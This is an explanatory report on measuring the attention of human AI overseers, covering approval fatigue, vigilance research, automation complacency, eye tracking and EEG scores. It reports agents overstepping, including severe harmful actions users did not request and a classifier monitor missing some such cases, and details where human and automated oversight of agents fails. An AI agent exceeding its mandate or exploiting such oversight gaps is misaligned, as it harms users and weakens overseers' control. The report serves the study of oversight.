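# Should the attention of human AI overseers be measured physiologically?

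## What AI overseers do and how their attention fails

Human overseers of artificial intelligence check what an AI system produces or does, and can reject or correct it. AI companies and their customers rely on them when a model learns from human ratings, when testers attack it to find its flaws, and when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser) asks permission for its next step. Their work is worth little if they aren't paying attention, and that is hard to see from the outside. Sensors might reveal inattention. A camera can follow the eyes, electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and software can log how long a person took and where the mouse went. Whether any of these is a sensible way to verify attention depends first on what overseers do and how their attention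 fails.

### Labelers, red-teamers and agent supervisors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a labeler typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then tune the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A choice made without reading the answers counts as much in the reward model's training as a careful one.

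Inattentive labelers tend to repeat the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who sorted 3,565 Setswana tweets by sentiment. Agreement between the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Over the same weeks, the students gave the same label in longer and longer unbroken runs, a pattern the researchers call autopilot, which was clear in two of the three. The students also got faster, from about 20 seconds a tweet to under nine, but most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high, so speed alone did not identify the poor work. The best predictor of disagreement was how far apart in time the students had labeled the same tweet, and the later batches ran into exam season. A study of three people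 labeling tweets can't separate fatigue from these scheduling problems, and sorting tweets is simpler than comparing two long answers from a chatbot.

Problems in real preference data are harder to attribute to inattention. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But their explanation is mostly that people often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, which alert labelers do too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that labels may also shift with the labeler's condition during a session, and that this distortion may persist in the trained model. This is still a hypothesis, though the paper proposes an audit.

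Red-teamers write prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model before someone with worse motives does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes the work as creative and subversive, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) stresses that it requires people to imagine worst cases. Red-teamers produce the events themselves rather than watching for them in a stream of items. A lapse in attention would presumably mean reusing old attacks with minor changes or dropping a promising line too early. A red-teamer can also skim a harmful answer and fail to recognise it, but checking answers is the only part of the job that resembles a lookout's. Of the jobs described here, red-teaming fits the idea of vigilance least. A monitor designed for lookouts would probably give misleading results, because someone who stares out of the window for ten minutes may be composing a good attack.

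Agent supervisors are the closest to lookouts. Midway through a task, a coding agent pauses for permission to run a command or read a file, and the supervisor clicks to approve or reject. Most requests are harmless, and after enough of them people stop reading, which is known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two hypothetical safety filters, one that passes five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that passes five hundred. With the second filter, the reviewer is primed to keep clicking by the three-hundredth routine approval, and approves a malicious request that comes late in the sequence.

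*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% reported that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and connected tools. Developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write were about as likely to report this habit as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance). Those who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to report it than those who did not (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that was not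 meant to be representative, but respondents had little apparent reason to invent a bad habit.

Some oversight failures that look like fatigue are caused by bad approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and the files they handle, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. A supervisor could read that request with full attention and still approve it.

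### What "attention" can mean

Attention can mean several things, and a measurement of one is easily presented as a measurement of another. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the psychology, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) sort them by whether they have a target. Alertness is a general readiness to respond, with no particular target, and is roughly how awake a person is. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a target, in this case rare but critical events, over a long period, as when driving on an empty motorway where almost nothing requires a response.

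Attention is different from both gaze direction and effective oversight, which here means review that finds a real error and leads to its correction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard, judging oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, oversight is ineffective if the errors get through, however long the overseer watches.

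When an agent asks to delete a database, its supervisor may be fully alert but reading her phone, or looking at the command but thinking about something else. She may read every word and think hard about it without knowing that this database is the live one. Or she may see the danger but have no way to stop the action; Gaube and colleagues treat both understanding and control as preconditions for intervening. Conversely, a sleepy supervisor can still catch a glaring error. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard about sessions full of prompting and approving in which the user never examined what the agent was doing. They then recorded gaze and heart signals from people working with a coding agent.

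An instrument measures at most one or two of these things. A camera that detects drooping eyelids gives evidence about alertness, and an eye tracker measures gaze. Inferring effective oversight from either requires separate evidence.

### The vigilance decrement

The study of failing vigilance began in 1943, when the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the laboratory version of the job that he built. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps, it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. This is easy for a minute, but Mackworth had people do it for up to two hours.

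Detection dropped sharply after the first half hour and stayed low. This decline in detecting rare events as time on task grows is called the vigilance decrement. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. In another condition, Mackworth had observers wait for a telephone message while they watched. The message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but detection jumped when it arrived. Mackworth also warned some observers to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. The warning made no difference, so telling people that the next stretch matters does not seem to be enough to improve detection.

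After eighty years, psychologists still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. One theory is that watching is hard work and drains a limited resource. Another is that it is so dull that the mind wanders. A third is that people keep weighing, unconsciously, whether their effort would be better spent on something else. Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may see as well as ever but become more reluctant to report a signal. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent work that attributes much of the decrement to reluctance. For an agent supervisor, this would mean becoming readier to click "approve" while still awake, looking at the screen and able to spot the danger if pressed, so a drowsiness sensor would have little to detect.

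Some researchers doubt that the decrement matters outside the laboratory, and one very large study supports them. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts in the English screening programme. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, about as rare as the skips on Mackworth's clock. The experts' ability to find it did not decline over as many as 200 consecutive cases. They got faster, from about 74 seconds a case to 55. They also sent fewer women for further tests (4.66% at the start of a session, 3.24% by the 200th case), so their overall accuracy rose.

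This is strong evidence that the decrement is not inevitable, but the people studied were trained specialists who set their own pace, took breaks when they liked and knew that a miss might lead to a death. Few AI overseers work under such conditions. A developer can in principle take as long as she wants to answer a permission request, but the agent sits idle until she does, and the request has usually interrupted something else she was doing.

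### Automation complacency

Reviewers become less attentive with time on task, but they also check a system less because it has worked well so far, which psychologists call automation complacency. This complacency grows with the system's record of success and can be complete even in a rested person who has just started work.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about power stations, chemical plants and flight decks, is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They leave the operator the tasks they can't automate, along with the new duties of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Citing Mackworth, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very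 little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and people don't closely watch a device that has worked for years.

Operators also struggle to take over when the automation fails, because skills fade without use and a failure is likely to demand more skill than usual. A more awkward problem arises when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for the operator to judge decisions that she could not have made herself and that come too fast for her to follow.

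Plant managers had long tried to make operators pay attention by requiring them to log instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." An AI overseer can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving, so the click doesn't prove that they were paying attention.

Overseeing an AI agent closely resembles her set-up, except that the overseer often chooses how much to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed users of the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had switched from checking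 each step to watching for trouble, rather than becoming complacent.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also published the best-known measurement of how well people review agent actions. The company wanted to replace most permission requests with "auto mode", in which a second AI model, a classifier, reads each action and blocks the dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers.

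Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

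The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only six that it had let through. Testers who met the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, but those who had already seen 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

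Anthropic was testing its own product and stood to benefit if the humans scored poorly. The testers were also working outside their own projects, so none of their code was at risk, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. People guarding their own production servers would probably do better, but the trial does not show how much better. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers at different points and does not measure any one tester's decline. Anthropic did not report whether testers were randomly assigned to encounter the command early or late.

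Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, as graded by a model. However, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The company acknowledged that switching to auto mode was arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

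Early in the session, when testers were fresh, they approved about five in six dangerous commands. Even with generous allowances for the study's design, that 17% rejection rate is more striking than the later fall to 5%. Most of the problem existed before fatigue had time to build up, so a device that detected only fatigue could at best have brought the late testers back to a very poor starting level.

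Anthropic also published figures on what Claude Code users approve in ordinary work. They accept 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of whole plans. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users also probably reject many plans because they wanted something else done, not because they noticed a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that the same people who click through a stream of commands will stop and object when a decision matters enough to them.

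### Why anyone would want a sensor

The 97% figure leads to the strongest argument for measuring attention. A supervisor who reads and understands a request before approving it leaves the same single line in the log as one who clicks without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving as easily as growing trust. Often there isn't even a log. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited what their agents did.

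Review times help a little in detecting failing attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes treating a drop in review times as a warning sign if approval rates stay constant. But the mammography experts also sped up during their sessions, without missing more cancers.

Errors are too rare for employers to judge reviewers by how many they catch, which would be the obvious alternative to measuring their attention. Only 0.8% of agent actions in Anthropic's usage data appeared to be irreversible, and presumably few of those were mistakes. The company had collected only 52 cases of overstepping for its test. If a reviewer answers 100 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, she sees a dangerous request about once every ten working days. To tell a reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous requests from one who catches 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80%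 power, an employer needs about 20 such requests, or about 200 working days. The employer must also find out which ones she missed, and unless someone planted them, a miss may stay unknown until the damage appears.

Labelers are even harder to judge this way. Noise in preference data often exceeds 20%, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), and there is usually no recorded correct answer to check a label against.

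A sensor takes readings continuously, including during the hundreds of harmless requests that precede a dangerous one, so it could detect a lapse in attention before the reviewer makes an error. The employer would then know when to call a break. Half an hour's rest was enough to bring Mackworth's observers back to full performance.

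## Eye tracking and cameras: what gaze shows and what it misses

A camera is the cheapest sensor for measuring a reviewer's attention, because nearly every laptop already has one. It can show where on the screen she is looking and how far open her eyes are. Inferring from a video of her face that she read a command takes several steps, and each step adds some error or an assumption.

### From a picture of the eye to a place on the screen

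Laboratory eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film them. *RELAY* describes the common arrangement, in which the pupil looks dark because most of the light enters the eye and stays there, while the cornea (the clear front surface) reflects the lamp as a bright spot. The pupil moves relative to this spot when the eye turns, but the two move more or less together when the head shifts sideways. The tracker can therefore distinguish a turn of the eye from a movement of the head by measuring the gap between them.

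The software must convert this measurement into a position on the screen, and the right conversion varies from person to person because their eyes differ. To calibrate the software before a session, the user looks at a series of dots in known positions, often nine, and the software works out the conversion for her eyes. A careful researcher then shows more dots and measures how far the estimates fall from them.

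A webcam has no infrared lamp, so the software must estimate gaze from an ordinary picture in which the eyes take up a small part of the frame. WebGazer, the most widely used program, uses the user's clicks to learn how the appearance of her eyes relates to positions on the screen. Newer programs use neural networks trained on many faces.

Webcams typically produce 30 to 60 estimated gaze points a second, and the fastest laboratory trackers produce up to 2,000. Software then groups the points into fixations, the pauses during which people take in most visual information, and saccades, the rapid jumps between pauses. Researchers use different rules for this grouping. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) counted a fixation when gaze stayed within one degree for at least 100 milliseconds. *Same Scrutiny,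 More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), a study of code review, required more than 200 milliseconds. A pause of 150 milliseconds would therefore count as a fixation in the first study but not in the second.

Finally, the software assigns each fixation to an area of interest, a region someone has marked on the screen. In the image study, these areas were the left picture, the right picture and the text prompt. A finding such as "she spent four seconds on the command" depends on the tracker putting her gaze in the right region.

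### How many lines off

Researchers report an eye tracker's error as an angle. At viewing distance *d*, an error of θ moves the estimated gaze point by *d* × tan θ, so a one-degree error at 60 cm moves it by 1.05 cm. Lines of code on a desktop monitor are roughly half a centimetre apart, so this error is about two lines.

*Eye tracker calibration* reports that manufacturers state errors of between 0.3° and 0.75° for 15 infrared trackers, and notes that laboratories may get larger errors. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an error of 0.76° on their participants.

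The accuracy of webcam eye tracking depends heavily on the conditions. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023), in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, recorded 19 people with a webcam and a leading infrared tracker at the same time. The average error was 1.4° for the webcam and about 0.9° for the infrared tracker. But nobody wore glasses, calibration took five minutes, and the software recalibrated every few trials and interrupted anyone who moved too far from the starting position. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested 505 people on their own computers. The average error was 2.39 cm just after calibration, 3.18 cm on a second set of dots, and 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. Glasses increased the error in all three measurements. In a separate group of 101 people, WebGazer,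 another webcam tracker, was off by 4.51 cm. Both teams were testing trackers they had developed themselves, so the figures for those trackers are probably favourable.

| Tracker and conditions | Error | Distance on screen at 60 cm | Lines of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, makers' figures (*Eye tracker calibration*) | 0.3–0.75° | 0.3–0.8 cm | 0.6–1.6 |
| Infrared, measured in the image study (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | 0.76° | 0.8 cm | 1.6 |
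| Webcam, laboratory (Kaduk and colleagues) | 1.4° | 1.5 cm | 3 |
| Webcam, own computer, just calibrated (Belopolsky and Perdreau) | 2.3° | 2.4 cm | 5 |
| The same, after the game | 3.6° | 3.8 cm | 7.5 |
| WebGazer, own computer | 4.3° | 4.5 cm | 9 |

WebGazer can do much worse than that. *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking* (Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis, 2026) tested a 2016 version on a small laptop, with one click per calibration dot, and found average errors of about 7 to 10 cm, depending on the settings. Always guessing the middle of the screen would give an average error of about 9 cm on that display, if the targets were spread evenly over it.

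A coding agent's permission prompt is often only a few lines long. A webcam might show that the supervisor looked at that part of the screen, but it can't show which line she looked at, let alone whether her eyes reached a dangerous argument at the end of a command. Even a good infrared tracker struggles with single lines. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes its tracker as able to locate gaze to a single line of 10-point text. But Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an error of 0.76° with the same model, which is about two such lines at the 70 cm viewing distance in *An Eye for Trust*.

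Many questions about gaze don't need high precision. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) repeats the old advice that a very basic tracker will do if the question is only whether people looked left or right. That is roughly the question when a labeler compares two answers side by side. If the answers are in wide columns, a recently calibrated webcam should usually be enough to show whether she looked at both. An employer needs even less precision to find out whether a supervisor was looking at her phone.

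### Drooping eyelids

A camera can measure sleepiness more easily than gaze, because the software only has to find the eyelids. The standard measure is PERCLOS, the share of time the eyelids are at least 80% closed. Suppose a rested reviewer blinks 15 times a minute, and each blink keeps her eyelids that far closed for a tenth of a second. Her PERCLOS is 1.5 seconds in 60, or 2.5%. If she gets drowsy and each closure lasts half a second, the same 15 blinks give 12.5%. Software can also report how often she blinks and how long each blink lasts, which distinguishes many quick blinks from a few long closures. Driver-facing cameras in cars use such measures.

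PERCLOS detects drowsiness because people's eyelids droop as they fall asleep, but eyelids don't droop when someone has merely stopped reading. A developer who clicks through forty permission prompts while thinking about something else keeps his eyes open and blinks much as usual, and so does a labeler who always picks the left-hand answer to finish sooner.

Blink and eyelid measures can also make an alert reviewer look drowsy, since looking down at a keyboard lowers the upper lids. Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring*, reviewed 47 studies that recorded eyes and brain together, and found that fatigue, stress and mental workload leave overlapping traces. A change in a reviewer's readings could therefore mean that she is tiring or that she is working hard on a difficult command. Studies that combined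 eye measures with EEG generally classified these states more accurately than those that used only one. But distinguishing fatigue from hard work is not the same as detecting whether a reviewer is reading carefully.

### Gaze in a labeler's task

The image study resembles the labeler's job in RLHF. Thirty people each judged 60 pairs of AI-generated pictures, for a total of 1,800 trials. They saw a text prompt and two pictures, pressed a key for the one they preferred, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A choice took 11 seconds on average. People divided their gaze about evenly between the pictures until the last second or so, when it shifted towards the one they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that picture about 80% of the time.

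A simple statistical model predicted the choice correctly 68% of the time from gaze over the whole trial, excluding the final fixation, compared with 50% for guessing. The final fixation alone predicted it correctly 76% of the time. These results are interesting as psychology but of little use to an employer, because the labeler has just pressed a key to show which picture she prefers.

The result on confidence is more useful. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to separate high-confidence choices from all the others, and the best single predictor was the number of times the eyes switched between the two pictures. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for labelling every choice "not highly confident". Adding the rest of the gaze data lowered accuracy to 62%.

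The number of switches has a smaller lead over response time on the other measure the researchers report. Given one high-confidence choice and one less confident choice, each drawn at random, the number of switches ranks them correctly about 70% of the time and response time about 66%. An employer can record response times without filming anybody, so this small improvement would have to justify using a camera.

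A confident labeler can also be wrong, for example after misreading the prompt. Another labeler, faced with two nearly equal answers, may look back and forth to compare them carefully. Participants switched their gaze more often when their confidence was low (0.38 times per second, against 0.31 when it was high), so treating switching as a sign of bad work would penalise some of the most conscientious labelers. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving confident judgments more weight in training, filtering out uncertain ones, or sending uncertain ones for a second review. A second review seems the safest of these, because it doesn't assume that the confident labeler was right.

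The researchers had asked everyone to pay attention and judge each pair carefully, so the data probably contain few careless choices. We therefore can't tell from them how well gaze would reveal a labeler who had stopped trying. It should at least catch the most obvious case, in which someone picks a winner without looking at both pictures and so has not compared them.

### Longer looks at AI-written code

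For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations and had each review four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but comments marked some passages as the work of an AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passage carried this label for some reviewers but not for others, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label and not from the quality of the code.

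Reviewers looked longer at code with the label. Their fixations lasted about 15 seconds (60%) longer in total on a 25-line passage and about five seconds (33%) longer on a six-line passage, but the difference was negligible on very short ones. The length of their saccades did not change. Saccades are usually longer when someone skims than when they read line by line, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had looked for longer without being more thorough. Many reviewers had said in interviews that they were more thorough with AI code.

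I would not infer from this that the extra time was wasted.

Saccade length is an indirect measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a function twice is more thorough than one who reads it once at the same pace, even though her average saccade is no shorter. Fourteen reviewers also used the prompt in the label, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check that the code did what the prompt asked. That takes time, and it's a sensible way to review.

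We can't tell from the study whether looking longer helped, because Khojah and colleagues did not score who found the faults they had planted in all four files. They planted the faults to make the task realistic, and told reviewers that nobody would assess their performance. They cite earlier work in which longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. Yabesi and colleagues did measure performance, in 37 students who reviewed six Java patches under the name of a senior or a junior developer. The label changed how the students spread their gaze but made no significant difference to their performance. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

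Gaze records have a clear advantage over asking people what they looked at, because people can misremember. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. So a reviewer who sincerely reports having checked every line may be wrong.

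### Looking without seeing

The best evidence that people can look directly at something without noticing it comes from radiologists. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues, described by Wu and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched stacks of lung scans for nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last case, where it was easy to see for anyone who knew about it. Twenty of the 24 failed to notice it, and eye tracking showed that those who missed it had looked directly at it for 329 milliseconds on average.

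Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was a finding that matters to a patient, such as a large breast mass, rather than a gorilla. Expertise seems to offer little protection. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 studies and found that 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of novices, a difference that could be due to chance. In Robson and Tangen (2023), *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did, perhaps because they were better at ignoring what was irrelevant to the match. A developer checking an agent's code for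 logical errors could likewise look straight at a line that sends a password to a stranger's server and not notice what it does.

Kundel and colleagues used eye tracking to sort the nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays into three kinds of failure. In a failure of search, the radiologist's eyes never reach the nodule. In a failure of recognition, they rest on it only briefly. In a failure of decision, they stay long enough to suggest that she noticed something, but she doesn't report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that a look counted if it came within 2.8° of the nodule, and that a gaze time of 600 milliseconds separated failures of recognition from failures of decision. About 30% of the misses were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision.

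Gaze can directly reveal only failures of search. In the other 70% of misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule, so a monitor that checked whether she looked would have passed her work. Gaze gives some hint of whether recognition or decision failed, but this depends on a single cutoff for viewing time, and *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise. Kundel and colleagues also knew where the nodules were. On a live task, nobody knows in advance where the error is, or whether there is one, so a monitor can only report which parts of the screen went unviewed.

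The 30% figure is for chest X-rays. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that search failures almost disappeared when radiologists watched a simulated flight through the colon, and that decision failures were relatively rare in chest CT. For agent supervisors, the share of search failures probably depends on how severe their approval fatigue is. A two-line prompt leaves little to search, so a supervisor who looks at it and misses the danger has most likely failed at recognition or decision. But a supervisor who approves the prompt without looking at it has failed at search, which a camera could detect.

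Requiring reviewers to look at everything would be a mistake. Experts look at less of an image than beginners because they know where problems can't be. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, but the part they searched contained 75% of the nodules. Wu and Wolfe call it foolish to build a system that won't let a radiologist continue until she has fixated every part of the image. The same rule would hold up an experienced programmer who skips the standard opening lines of a file.

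Gaze tracking may be more useful for prompting a second look than for certifying that the first was careful. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that radiologists usually dismiss healthy tissue quickly, often within a second, but that they looked for 3.1 seconds on average at the nodules they saw and still missed. When researchers showed radiologists where their gaze had lingered and let them read the image again, performance improved by 16%. Other experiments with gaze feedback have found no benefit, including two cited by Wu and Wolfe. A coding tool could similarly ask a supervisor to reconsider a line that she had stared at before approving it, though with a webcam it would have to highlight about ten lines to be reasonably sure of including the right one.

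## EEG and heart signals: how a vigilance score is made

On camera, a supervisor who stares at a command without taking it in looks much like one who reads it. EEG records brain activity, so it might distinguish the two, but it measures attention only indirectly. Software reduces the recording to a number, usually called a vigilance or engagement score, and the meaning of that number depends on a series of choices by the software's designers.

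### From the scalp to three frequency bands

When thousands of neighbouring brain cells are active together, their currents add up to a voltage that an electrode on the scalp can detect, typically tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). This voltage rises and falls in rhythms, which researchers sort into bands by frequency. The bands most relevant to vigilance are theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second, or hertz), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30). Beta is prominent when people are alert, while alpha and theta tend to grow stronger as they become drowsy.

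Blinks and muscles also produce voltages, often larger than the brain's. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with air traffic controllers, describes a typical way to remove them. The researchers recorded from 15 electrodes 256 times a second and kept only frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz. One electrode, on the forehead, served only to detect blinks, and software used its signal to correct the other channels. The software then cut the recording into overlapping two-second pieces and discarded any in which the voltage went beyond 100 microvolts, drifted by more than 10 microvolts a second, or jumped by more than 25 microvolts from one reading to the next. Brain activity doesn't produce such voltages or changes.

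For each remaining piece, the software calculated the power (strength) of the signal at each frequency. Adding up the power between 8 and 12 hertz gives alpha power, and the other bands work the same way. The exact frequencies vary from person to person, so each controller first sat for a minute with his eyes closed, which makes the alpha rhythm easy to find. The software then centred the bands on his own alpha peak. For someone with a peak at 9 hertz, the alpha band would be 7 to 11 hertz instead of 8 to 12.

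Some noise always remains. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, note that people with tired eyes may start to squint, and that their facial muscles then add power at high frequencies. Muscle and blink noise also tends to increase as people get tired, according to *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), a review of sensors for pilots. The recording therefore gets worse just when an employer would most want to rely on it.

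### The engagement index

The simplest score is the engagement index:

engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose a rested reviewer has a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 8 and a theta power of 4, in the software's units. Her index is 6 / (8 + 4) = 0.5. An hour later her alpha has risen to 12 and her theta to 6, so her index has fallen to 6 / 18 = 0.33. If she then squints at the screen and her facial muscles add 3 to the beta band, her index rises to 9 / 18 = 0.5, the same as when she was rested.

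*Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues, 2024) tested the index on 57 people using a NASA program that imitates a cockpit. The main job was to click on whichever of four gauges the program marked. In some blocks people also had to respond to radio messages, manage fuel tanks, or both. People with a higher index reacted more slowly to the gauges, the opposite of what we would expect if the index measured attention to the main job. The researchers suggest that these people were engaged with the side tasks. The index was also higher in the last block, a monotonous one with only the gauges, than in an identical block at the start, perhaps because people needed more effort to keep going.

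The researchers then tried to predict how many gauge signals people would miss. In their main statistical model, average reaction time and its variability were significant predictors, but the engagement index and a simpler ratio of beta to alpha were not. However, people missed few signals, and the EEG values were averaged over five and a half minutes, which would hide brief lapses.

*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the same NASA program and reports a more favourable result. Situation awareness is knowing what is going on in the task, and researchers usually measure it by freezing the simulation and asking people what is happening. In EEG from 29 people, the engagement index predicted the answers even after the researchers accounted for workload, difficulty, task performance and differences between individuals. So the index seems to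 carry some information about whether people are following events.

Festa and colleagues also found that awareness was about half as high when people only monitored the automation as when they did the work themselves. EEG distinguished these two conditions with 76% accuracy. An employer doesn't need electrodes to tell them apart, because the computer already records who is operating the controls. An agent supervisor monitors all day, so a useful measure would need to distinguish good monitoring from bad.

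### Calibrating a score to one person

Unlike the engagement index, which applies one formula to everybody, a classifier learns what each person's brain activity looks like during high and low vigilance. The person first provides examples of both states, and the software finds the measurements that best separate them, such as alpha power at the back of the head. It then gives each measurement a weight so that the weighted sum is near 1 for the high-vigilance examples and near 0 for the low-vigilance ones. During work, the software calculates the same sum from new data. Di Flumeri and colleagues averaged it over 30 seconds to smooth out jumps.

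The labels on the training examples are the weakest part of the method. Each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes before the experiment, and the researchers labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance". They had some grounds for this, since monotonous work is known to lower vigilance within about ten minutes, and during the first five minutes they asked two questions about the traffic to keep the controllers alert. But they did not check whether each controller's vigilance had actually fallen. The classifier could learn any difference between the two periods, including the effect of settling into the chair or of expecting a question, so a score near 1 means only that the recording resembles the first five minutes.

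Labels based on behaviour are better. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 students, who pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared during two ten-minute sessions. They were quickest in the first minute and slowest in the ninth, so the researchers trained the classifier on those two minutes. The score fell as reactions slowed, but the correlation was only −0.24, so the score accounted for about 6% of the variation in reaction time.

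The same team reanalysed the controllers' recordings and reported up to 84% accuracy in separating high from low vigilance. Cutting the number of electrodes from 16 to two made no significant difference with the controllers, which is encouraging for replacing the cap with something people would wear at a desk.

### Letting the score control the automation

In the main experiment, 14 professional controllers each supervised two 45-minute simulations based on traffic at Munich airport. In one, the automation ran at its highest level throughout, and the controller was to intervene only if aircraft risked coming too close. In the other, the system checked the EEG score every five minutes. If vigilance had been mostly low, it handed some of the work back to the controller, who then had to accept arriving aircraft by hand, deal with predicted conflicts and answer on-screen questions about the traffic.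 Once the score recovered, the system returned to full automation.

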